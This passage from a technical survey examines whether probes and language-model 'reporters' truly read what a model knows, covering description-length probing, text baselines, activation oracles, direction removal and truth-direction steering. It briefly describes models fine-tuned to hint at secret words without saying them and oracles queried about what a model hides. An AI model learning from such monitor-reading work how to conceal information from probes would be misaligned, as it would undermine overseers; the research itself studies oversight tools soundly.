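If Alice and Bob already had the same trained probe, Alice could use its predictions to compress the labels. Sending a label would take −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives that label. This is 0.07 bits at p = 0.95, 1 bit at p = 0.5, and 4.3 bits at p = 0.05, when the probe is confidently wrong. But Bob does not have the labels, so he cannot have trained the probe, and the message has to give him what he needs to reproduce its predictions.

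In a two-part code, Alice sends the probe first and then the labels:

L = L(weights) − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where xᵢ is an activation and yᵢ its label. Take eight true-or-false labels, which cost 8 bits without compression. Suppose Alice and Bob have agreed on a list of four possible probes, one of which gives every correct label a probability of 0.95. Naming that probe takes 2 bits and the labels take another 0.59, for a total of 2.59. If they had needed a list of 64 to include a probe that fits as well, naming it would have taken 6 bits, for a total of 6.59. The fit is the same in both cases, but the second probe costs more to specify.

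A real probe may have millions of weights, and sending each one precisely would be very wasteful. The variational code avoids this by treating weights as uncertain. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution α, and training finds the distribution β over weights that minimises

L = KL(β‖α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)],

where E_β is the average over weights drawn from β. A weight that has to be exact costs many bits, while one that can stay close to its prior costs almost nothing. The version that Voita and Titov used also removes units that the probe does not need.

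The online code never sends the weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, its random starting values and the training procedure. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without compression. Both then train the probe on these labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With K classes and S block boundaries t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S, the total is

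L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(y from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁), summed over i = 1, …, S − 1,

where θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. The code is short if the probe predicts well after only a few examples.

Now suppose Alice sends the same eight labels in blocks of two, two and four. The probabilities below are invented for two networks that store the same information about truth, one in a form the probe learns quickly and the other in a form it learns slowly.

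| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Convenient format: probability of correct label | Bits | Difficult format: probability of correct label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 5–8 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.95 |
| Total | | | 2.94 | | 6.95 |

Suppose that after training on all eight labels, both probes give every correct label a probability of 0.95, so their accuracy is the same. Someone who already had the final probe would need only 0.59 bits to encode the labels, so learning the probe accounted for 2.35 bits in the convenient format and 6.36 in the difficult one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this quantity as the area between the learning curve and the final loss.

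The excess is an upper bound on the size of the probe, measured as the description length of its trained parameters. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) relied on the intuition that the online code contains the trained model, since Bob, the receiver, ends up with it. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proved the bound, using a description length defined relative to the parameters that the training procedure tends to produce. A "simple" probe is therefore one that this procedure reaches easily, and another procedure could give a different ranking of probes.

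### The part-of-speech comparison on ELMo

Voita and Titov revisited Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment, using both real tags and random tags fixed for each word. Their probe was large, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a design known to have low selectivity.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Variational code, real (kilobits) | Variational code, random (kilobits) | Online code, real (kilobits) | Online code, random (kilobits) |
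|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 1, the accuracies are only 5.6 points apart, but the variational code is more than five times as long for random tags as for real ones. The probe also needed many more hidden units to learn the random tags. After pruning, its two hidden layers had 272 and 260 units for the random tags, compared with 55 and 35 for the real ones. At layer 0, where ELMo has not yet used the context, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the real tags still had the shorter code.

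Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on layer 0. Accuracy did not favour the real task in eight of them, while description length favoured it in all ten. Changing the random seed could reverse which of layers 1 and 2 had the higher accuracy, but layer 1 still had the shorter description length. Selectivity had favoured layer 2, which is compatible with this result because the random tags also have a longer description length on layer 2, and the ratio of random to real is slightly higher there (5.9 against 5.5).

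A shorter code doesn't show that the network learned the property in training. Voita and Titov also replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random matrices. On part-of-speech tags in a larger corpus, the variational code was 483 kilobits for the word vectors alone, 273 for the first random layer and 209 for the first trained one. Random mixing of the context accounted for about three quarters of the reduction from the word vectors to the trained layer. On another task, deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly longer for the trained second layer than for the random one (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits), while the online code was shorter for the trained layer (55 against 65). The two codes usually agree, but when the difference between layers is small, the result can depend on which code we use.

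Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues object that the variational code depends on the prior, and that a researcher could pick one that gives a favoured probe a short code. The number of labels can also change which representation has the shorter code. Suppose learning from one representation adds no bits to the code but leaves a loss of 0.3 bits per label, while learning from another adds 50 bits and leaves a loss of 0.05 bits per label. The first has the shorter code with 100 labels (30 bits against 55), but the second does with 1,000 (100 against 300).

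*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) responds to this by fixing the loss instead of the number of labels. Its measure, surplus description length, is the complexity of learning a predictor that reaches that loss. Pimentel and Cotterell reply that a surplus measured against the labels' true entropy still grows without limit as data accumulate if the probe's parameters are continuous, whereas Bayesian mutual information converges to a finite value.

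### What the measures imply for truth

The sentence "8,633 is a prime number" is false because 8,633 is 89 times 97, and we can work this out from the sentence alone. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) make the general point that when a mathematical problem has a single answer, the answer has no remaining entropy given the question, and models differ in whether they can extract it.

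Mutual information cannot define what a model knows. Because activations preserve the text, a true-or-false label of this kind has the same mutual information with the activations of a model that has factorised the number, a model that consistently calls it prime, and an untrained network. The same is true of a fraud label when a set of company accounts contains all the evidence. A large probe with enough labelled cases might learn to detect the fraud from the activations even if the model had never inferred it.

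Measures of effort come closer, because they can distinguish a model that has computed the conclusion from one that only encodes the evidence for it. But a probe can have a short code and still do a little of the work itself, as a linear probe would if it compared two stored numbers by subtracting one from the other.

Description lengths also depend entirely on the labels. On affirmative city sentences, "true" and "closely associated" produce the same list of labels, so the two properties have the same description length under any code. On negated sentences, each list is the other with every label flipped, so a probe that can learn one can learn the other with the same description length by reversing its weights. Only a mixture of affirmative and negated sentences can give the two properties different lengths. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, where the direction that reverses under negation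 is the stronger one, association would presumably have the shorter code. A researcher can compare two properties this way only after thinking of both and labelling the sentences for each. Labels from people who make mistakes also have their own description length.

Mao and colleagues tried to remove the labels from the training signal by training the language model itself, rather than a probe, using reinforcement learning with rewards decided by a coin toss. They proved that such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so any gain must come from what the model and the questions already contain. One checkpoint of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, started at 13.5% on synthetic arithmetic problems and gained 26.8 points on average, mostly because four of its eight runs improved greatly. The effect is unstable. Across twelve checkpoints from the same phase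 of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8. Measuring the change also requires the correct answers, so the method cannot be scored on questions whose answers nobody can check.

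## Could the answer come from the text alone, or from the reporter?

Activations preserve the text, so a probe can score well using clues that are available without any model. To check for this, researchers remove some or all of what the network has learned and see whether the probe still scores well. Three common baselines each remove something different.

| Baseline | What it removes | What it keeps |
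|---|---|---|
| Probe on an untrained network with the same architecture | Everything the network learned | The words, their positions, and a random mixture of each word with its context |
| Probe on input embeddings, the vectors a network looks up for its tokens before the first layer | All processing by the layers | A learned vector for each token, but no word order if the probe averages them |
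| Classifier on the text | The whole network | Counts of words or short strings of characters, length, punctuation |

A probe has to beat all of these baselines, because each can succeed where the others fail. Suppose a probe for harmful requests is trained on prompts about poison, and the word "toxin" appears only in the test set. Learned embeddings place the two words close together, while an untrained network and a word counter represent them as unrelated. If the label depends on a combination of words, an untrained network may capture it by randomly mixing context, but a linear probe on averaged embeddings cannot. If the harmful prompts happen to be longer, a classifier that uses only length will easily detect the difference, while averaging the embeddings mostly hides it.

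We can attribute a probe's gain over the embedding baseline to the layers, and its gain over the untrained network to training. Some researchers randomise only the layers and keep the trained embeddings, as Voita and Titov did with ELMo. This baseline is harder to beat, but it retains what the network learned in its embeddings.

On the city sentences, a linear probe on averaged embeddings cannot match cities to countries, and an untrained network has learned no geography. If no city appears in both training and test, all three baselines should therefore score about 50%, and a near-perfect probe must be using something the model learned. This doesn't establish what that is, since the early-layer probes on Llama-3.1-8B would pass too.

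### Two probes that had to compete with the text

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained linear probes on models from six families to predict whether a human or an AI had written a German text. On 300 short chat messages, the probes had a median AUROC of about 0.83 (converted from Laubrock's sensitivity measure). A probe on the averaged input embeddings reached about 0.85, and a classifier on single words and word pairs reached about 0.89. The probes' score is therefore no evidence that the models computed anything about authorship beyond what can be predicted from the words alone.

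A tie like this leaves open whether the model has the information, but it suggests that the probe may be relying on patterns specific to one set of texts. When Laubrock applied probes trained on newspaper articles to the chat messages, the probes for the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models tended slightly to rank the messages in reverse order, with a median AUROC of about 0.37.

Harmful requests are harder for the text classifier if the prompts are well chosen. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words. For example, a safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, and an unsafe one asks how to kill a person. Tsatsos trained a linear probe on each of four models and tested it only on types of prompt it had not seen. The text classifiers used words, word pairs,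 strings of three to five characters, or length alone, and the character strings worked best.

Tsatsos then tested everything on OR-Bench, a benchmark by other authors, which contains toxic prompts and harmless ones that merely sound dangerous.

| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
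| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Best text classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | |

On XSTest, the probes led by 0.15 to 0.20. On OR-Bench, the lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and for Llama-3.1-8B it was within the margin of error. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so they were not simply flagging prompts indiscriminately. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly read the appearance of harm. The OR-Bench labels come from the benchmark's own moderation process, which may also make mistakes, so those results call for some caution.

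Even the probes' large lead over the text classifier on XSTest is not all due to the models' layers. The classifier had to learn what words mean from a few hundred prompts, while the probes started from a model trained on a large part of the internet. A probe on the input embeddings would show how much of the lead comes from word meanings alone.

A probe or reporter shouldn't have to beat every possible text classifier, because a good enough classifier could work out anything that the text determines. For a linear probe, a sensible baseline is a simple text classifier trained on the same labels. Word counts are far too weak a baseline for a reporter that is itself a large language model.

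### Reporters that are language models

A linear probe answers one question, which its designer chooses in advance. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) wanted a reporter that could answer any question about a model's activations in ordinary language. Their reporter starts as a copy of the model under study, which they call the target. They fine-tune the reporter to answer questions about the target's activations, which they insert into the reporter's early layers.

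To make the training data, Pan and colleagues put an instruction such as "Be a pirate" before an ordinary question and recorded the target model's activations. Another language model wrote questions and answers about the instruction, such as what the target's goal is. A reporter could learn to answer these questions by reading the word "pirate" from the activations at that word. To prevent this, they often gave the reporter only the activations from the text after the instruction, which retain some trace of the instruction.

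They then tested the reporter on facts. For example, they gave it the activations for a phrase containing "LeBron James" and asked which sport the person plays. It was right about 70% of the time on average across six kinds of fact, compared with 38% for linear probes. They took this as a sign that a more capable model is better at reading activations. But the reporter is a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has already learned which sport LeBron James plays, so it only needs to get the name from the activations.

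In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) test this. They call information privileged if we can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. In their simplest check, they give the original text and the question, but no activations, to an ordinary copy of the model. On the same six kinds of fact, this baseline matched the reporter with Llama 3.1 8B (both scored 0.64) and beat it with Ministral 8B (0.68 against 0.61).

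Equal scores do not prove that both answers were produced in the same way. Li and colleagues therefore checked whether the reporter could answer by first recovering the input text. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations at layer 15, then passed the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama. The average score over the six kinds of fact was again 0.64. This method did worse than the reporter on athletes' sports (0.76 against 0.84) and better on the countries that foods come from (0.59 against 0.45). So a reporter could get these results by recovering the text and answering from its own memory, a shortcut that later work calls text inversion.

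For a stricter test, the target has to know something that the reporter does not. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target on biographies of invented people, each with a home country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. The reporter never saw the biographies. They then gave it the target's activations on text about one of these people and asked for the facts. The outcome depended on how easy the facts were to guess:

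- When the facts suited the names, the reporter got 72% of the countries right. An ordinary model that had never seen the biographies got 36% from the text alone.
- When Li and colleagues shuffled the facts among the people, the reporter's accuracy was between 0% and 8%. Its answers matched the original facts, which this target had never learned, better than the shuffled ones it had.
- When the facts themselves were made-up words, the reporter got none right.

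The last result comes from a harsh test of the reporter, which would have had to spell out words that were new to it. The shuffled version is a fairer test because every answer is an ordinary word.

In the reverse test, they taught the reporter biographies of invented people and gave it activations from a target that had not learned them. A reporter that relied only on the activations would have had nothing to report, but this one's answers matched the biographies between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these matches could be guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. Still, the average of 27% was no lower than the 24% in a separate test where the target had learned the biographies too.

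### Replies and better controls

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, responded to an earlier version of this criticism by training reporters on a more varied set of about a million examples. They tested the reporters on their own version of the shuffled biographies, asking a reporter trained on the original model to read a fine-tuned copy. Accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% for the open models, and reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The input contained only the person's name, so this is some evidence that the reporter reads the target.

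The low figures are also partly due to the target models. These fine-tuned models answered open questions about the people correctly more than 80% of the time but were close to chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. Their activations may not have contained the facts in a usable form.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, looked for cases where recovering the text would not help. They gave Qwen 3 32B maths problems, some complete and some missing a necessary number, and found 54 pieces of reasoning that appeared word for word in both conditions, such as "That means we only need to". The model's state should have differed between the two conditions, but the oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of the 54 cases.

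They also asked an oracle what the model was hiding about topics censored in China. The oracle's answers sometimes revealed more when they gave it no activations, because it was drawing on its own knowledge of the topics. A later paper, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends comparing answers with and without activations as a standard check.

Some of the criticism turned out to be about thresholds. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026) point out that oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test for flattery, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, of 0.83. Thresholds cannot explain all the poor results, since Jakkli and colleagues already used AUROC in their flattery test and got 0.60 at best.

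Bauer and colleagues also changed the training. They split the target's written reasoning in two, gave the oracles activations only from the first part, and asked questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first. With this and other changes, the score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They found that the oracles still often invent things.

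The most convincing evidence that such reporters can read more than text comes from an experiment that held the text constant. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used three copies of a model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word without ever saying it. All three processed the same user message, and the same reporter described their activations. At 12% to 25% of the positions, it named the secret of the copy it was reading. The text and the reporter's own knowledge were the same each time, so neither can explain this result.

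The reporter in that experiment is part of a natural language autoencoder, which trains without labelled answers. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The description can still be unfaithful, because a wrong detail barely affects the reconstruction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by falsifying one claim in each description. The altered descriptions still identified the right activation among 40 candidates 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the originals. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the standard training makes descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. More training does not reliably fix this. Bazzani and Mossing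 (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that it eventually worsens some results on tests such as surfacing latent knowledge.

### What a reporter of truth would have to pass

The reporter's own knowledge is most misleading when the question is about truthfulness. Given activations for "Paris is in Italy", a reporter can recover the sentence and use its own knowledge of geography to answer "false", whatever the target believes. Training may even encourage this. Karvonen and colleagues included the question "Is this statement true?" in training, and if the label is the actual truth, a reporter can answer correctly without learning anything about the target's beliefs. A linear probe is much less able to do this because it starts with no knowledge of geography.

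The reporter has to be compared with an ordinary copy of itself that is given the statement as text. Removing the activations is not enough, because the question "Is this statement true?" does not contain the statement, so any reporter without activations can only guess. A reporter that uses the activations merely to recover the statement would easily pass that check.

Even then, we would learn little from a normal test set. Suppose the target is wrong about 20 out of 1,000 city sentences and the reporter's own knowledge is perfect. A reporter that ignores the target's beliefs still agrees with them on 980 sentences, or 98%. If we score against the facts, as is usual, this reporter gets 100% and one that faithfully reports the target's beliefs gets 98%, so the wrong reporter scores higher. The two reporters differ only on the 20 sentences the target gets wrong, where the first agrees with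 the target 0% of the time and the second 100%.

Li and colleagues propose building a test from such disagreements, either by fine-tuning the target or by using events that happened after one model's training cutoff but before the other's. If the reporter changes its answer when it receives the target's activations, it may be reading the target's knowledge.

A version for truthfulness could combine this with the secret-word design. We would invent a few hundred cities and fine-tune two copies of the target on conflicting accounts, so that one learns Veldra is in Norway and the other learns it is in Chile. We would check that each copy gives its own answer consistently when we reword the question. Both copies would then read "The city of Veldra is in Norway", and a reporter that has not been trained on any facts about Veldra would predict whether each copy takes the sentence to be true.

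A reporter that reads the target's beliefs should answer "true" for the first copy and "false" for the second. A reporter that relies on the text and its own knowledge has no basis for distinguishing the copies. If it gives the same answer for both, exactly one answer is right, so its accuracy is 50% regardless of its knowledge. Experimenters therefore don't need to know what the reporter believes about each city.

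If the reporter failed, we would need a further check, because the fine-tuned models of Karvonen and colleagues handled yes-or-no questions poorly. A reporter can also fail to name a concept that is present in the activations, so *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) measures presence and naming separately. We could train a linear probe on both copies' activations for some of the cities and test it on the others. If the probe correctly identifies which sentences each copy believes and the reporter does not, the fault is with the reporter.

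Success would also be ambiguous if every sentence were affirmative, because fine-tuning on "Veldra is in Norway" also makes that copy associate the two names closely. As with the real cities, the test needs negated sentences to separate association from belief.

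## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Suppose a truth probe passes every check so far: it cannot have memorised its answers, its description length is short, and no classifier trained on the text scores nearly as well. Truth is then easy to decode from the activations, but the model may not use it when it answers.

Networks often carry information that their task does not need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained one version on about 70,000 pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still predicted the tense of new sentences from one such network's activations with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. When the same kind of network was trained on equally many pairs in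 mixed tenses, the probe scored 82.9%.

Much of this information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When the networks started from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, again with almost no difference between mixed tenses (63.8%) and past tense only (63.1%). In a simpler experiment, the network judged whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random, and a probe detected it with accuracy well above chance. They conclude that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success.

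### Removing what the probe found

A direct way to test for use is to remove the property from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. For a linear probe with weights w, the simplest removal subtracts the part of the activation that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w·h)w/|w|².

Afterwards w·h′ = 0 for every input, so the probe gives every example the same score. The model then continues its computation from h′ instead of h.

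In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) repeated this step, training a linear probe, removing its directions and training a new probe on what remained, until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They applied this to BERT's last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. The word was visible in the input, and BERT got about 94% right without any removal. Removing many directions harms the model whatever they contain, so for comparison they also removed the same number of random directions.

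| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed, of 768 | Words right after random removal (%) | Words right after removing the property (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
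| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The probes easily found where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removing the property (0.085). Part of speech clearly mattered. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT and removed information about the 12 part-of-speech tags, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT then predicted "rotate" where the original word was "and".

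The 7.1% result for dependency labels is much weaker evidence than it appears. Removing 738 of 768 directions leaves very little of the activation, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. With the word hidden, accuracy fell to 4.7% under both kinds of removal, so that test gives no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels.

Removing a property can also remove others that correlate with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back as extra inputs and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for the 45 part-of-speech tags but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, so they had evidently removed more than they intended when removing dependency information.

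### A feature stored twice

Many researchers skip the repetition and remove only the direction of a single probe. A two-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. Let y be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and suppose the network stores it in both entries of the activation, so that h = (y, y). A probe that uses only the first entry has w = (1, 0), and removing its direction gives

h′ = (0, y).

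The old probe is now useless, but a new probe with w = (0, 1) classifies every sentence correctly. The effect on the model's answers depends on which entry the later layers use. If they use the second, the answers don't change, and we would wrongly conclude that the model does not use truth. If they use the first, the model can no longer answer reliably, even though the activation still encodes whether the sentence is true.

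Spreading the probe's weight over both entries does not solve this in general. With w = (3, 1), w·h is 4y and |w|² is 10, so

h′ = (y, y) − 0.4y(3, 1) = (−0.2y, 0.6y),

and a new probe can again read y from either entry. Only a probe that points exactly along (1, 1), the line from the average false activation to the average true one, would leave nothing behind. Training a probe to classify well does not guarantee this, because it may rely more on whichever copy is less noisy.

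Jiang gives the example of h = (y, y), which stores y twice, and shows that trained networks behave the same way. The experiments covered 15 combinations of architecture and task, with four training runs each. After Jiang removed the probe's direction, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 runs. The information was still there, so neither a large drop in the network's performance nor the absence of one could show whether the network needed it.

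Removing directions repeatedly reversed the conclusion. On two of the tasks, tracking whether a count is odd or even and tracking a sequence of permutations, removing one direction had reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. When Jiang removed up to 100 of the 128 directions, stopping early if probes fell to chance, nine of the ten combinations lost between 78% and 98% of that accuracy. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%.

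On a third task, tracking how deeply brackets are nested, Jiang's removal always ran to the limit of 100 directions, and removing that many random directions lowered the transformer's performance by 59%. BERT's dependency labels had the same problem. The difference is much clearer at 32 directions, where removing the probes' directions lowered performance by 83% and removing random ones lowered it by 4%.

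Even a thorough removal tests only whether the model needs the linearly readable version of a property. In one run on a Mamba network, which has no attention, removing 23 directions brought linear probes down to 0.514 on the odd-or-even task, where chance is 0.5, but the network still solved the task. It presumably kept the count in a form that linear probes cannot read.

Removal can also show which parts of a truth probe the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features, to break down a true/false probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It ranks the features by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.10. Removing features that ranked highly on both flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that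 ranked highly only by probe weight flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The probe therefore relied partly on features the model used, but its weights alone could not identify them.

### Adding a truth direction

Instead of removing a direction, we can push activations along it to see whether the model starts to treat false statements as true. Marks and Tegmark first looked for where to push. They ran LLaMA-2-13B on a false sentence, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding one from the same sentence about Toronto. Replacements in three places moved the model's answer towards "TRUE": at the city's name, at the end of the sentence, and at the last token before the answer. They chose to push at the end of the sentence, where the activations can reflect the whole statement but the model has not yet produced its answer.

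They then trained probes on one topic and tested the probes' directions on another. The prompt contained two Spanish words with proposed translations, each labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a third for the model to judge. For false statements, they added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of the statement. They scaled the direction so that adding it to the average activation for false statements in the probe's training data would give the same probe output as the average activation for true ones. For true statements, they subtracted it.

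The outcome is the difference D = P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), averaged over statements. For false statements, the size of the effect is

(D for false statements after the push − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

Suppose D is normally 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones. If the push raises D to 0.42 for false statements, the effect is 1.02/1.2 = 0.85. An effect of 0 means the push changed nothing, and 1 means the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones.

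| Probe's training data | Type of probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City sentences | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| City sentences | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| City sentences and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| City sentences and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
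| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from sentences about cities can thus control most of a model's judgment about Spanish vocabulary. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the direction than classification accuracy is. Accuracy is weak evidence of use because the two types of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, yet in the 13B model their directions differed greatly in effect. Marks and Tegmark attribute the difference to logistic regression, which tilts its direction to avoid interference from other features. The tilt helps with classification, but pushing along the tilted direction misses part of what the model uses.

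The last two rows show why moving an answer does not reveal what the direction represents. Their training data contained no factual claims, only text ending in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. Probes trained on it did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements, yet the difference-of-averages direction from the same data moved the 13B model 70% of the way from false to true. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and likelihood are strongly correlated in the Spanish statements (0.95, measured with LLaMA-2-70B). The correlation is −0.89 in the negated versions, so repeating the intervention on them would be a natural way to separate truth from likelihood.

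Later work has also found large effects. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), pushing along difference-of-averages directions switched almost all true/false answers in every model family tested except Qwen. These results come from the layer and strength that switched the most answers, so they are closer to an upper limit than to a typical effect. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that directions specific to one kind of statement steered the model better than directions that apply to many kinds, so the most widely applicable probe direction may not be the one that most influences a given answer.

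### Right in the activations, wrong in the answer

Laubrock looked for the opposite pattern, in which a probe finds the truth and the model's answers do not reflect it. Laubrock asked six base models, trained only to predict text, and their post-trained versions whether statements were true or false. The answers were scored by how strongly the model preferred "True" to "False", so a general tendency to say "False" would not lower the score. Two of the base models did badly on negated city sentences. The table gives AUROCs, converted from Laubrock's sensitivity measure.

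| Model | Probe trained on negated sentences | The model's own answers | Probe trained on affirmative sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, base | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, fine-tuned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The probe was already perfect before fine-tuning on example dialogues corrected the models' answers. To find where fine-tuning made the difference, Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the base models at layer 16, at the tokens between the statement and the answer. On a subset of 300 pairs, this alone raised the AUROC of the answers from 0.67 to 0.99 in OLMo 2 and from 0.27 to 1.00 in Apertus. The later layers of the base models could evidently produce the right answer once they received the information in the right form. Laubrock interprets this to mean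 that the base models represented the truth but did not use it correctly when answering.

The perfect probe is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a probe trained only on negated sentences can read association with its weights reversed. The last column suggests that something like association was available, since the same probes would score 0.82 and 0.84 with their weights reversed. The base models may therefore never have combined the association with the word "not", in which case there was no truth value to misread.

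In OLMo 2, copying only the activations at the statement at layer 12 transferred 82% of the repair, which fits this explanation. In Apertus, the corresponding figure never exceeded 23%. Training one linear probe on affirmative and negated sentences together would be a better test, because a single probe cannot reverse its weights for only some of the sentences.

Laubrock's work on authorship avoids this difficulty. When asked whether a human or an AI had written the chat messages, the post-trained models had AUROCs between 0.28 and 0.58, far below the probes' median of about 0.83. Laubrock then fine-tuned OLMo 2 on data that included about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news articles. The model's AUROC on new articles rose to almost 1, compared with 0.54 when the labels were random, but its AUROC on the chat messages fell to 0.34. A small amount of training can therefore change whether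 a model uses information in its activations, and can make its answers less accurate on other kinds of text.

### Detecting an error without correcting it

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested whether shifting a model's activations could correct answers that a probe predicted would be wrong. They used seven models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B, and 500 trivia questions. They trained probes to predict whether an answer would be wrong, then added the difference-of-averages direction at one layer, just before the first word of the answer. They tried three strengths with each sign, and none of the 42 combinations of model, strength and sign turned a single wrong answer into a correct one.

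This does not show that the models ignore what the probes read. The probes were weak, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.73, and in the five largest models, the probability the model gave its own answer was a better predictor. Roy and colleagues point out that a push at one layer and one position may be the wrong intervention. A rate of 0% could mean that the push was too weak to change the answers, or that it changed them to other wrong ones.

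A more basic obstacle is that a trivia question needs a particular name or date, whereas changing "FALSE" to "TRUE" requires only a choice between two available words. If the model never learned the answer, no single direction can supply it for every question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports this contrast. One direction could control whether a model began to refuse, but pushing along a direction for correctness flipped only a few borderline answers, and the sign of the push made no difference.

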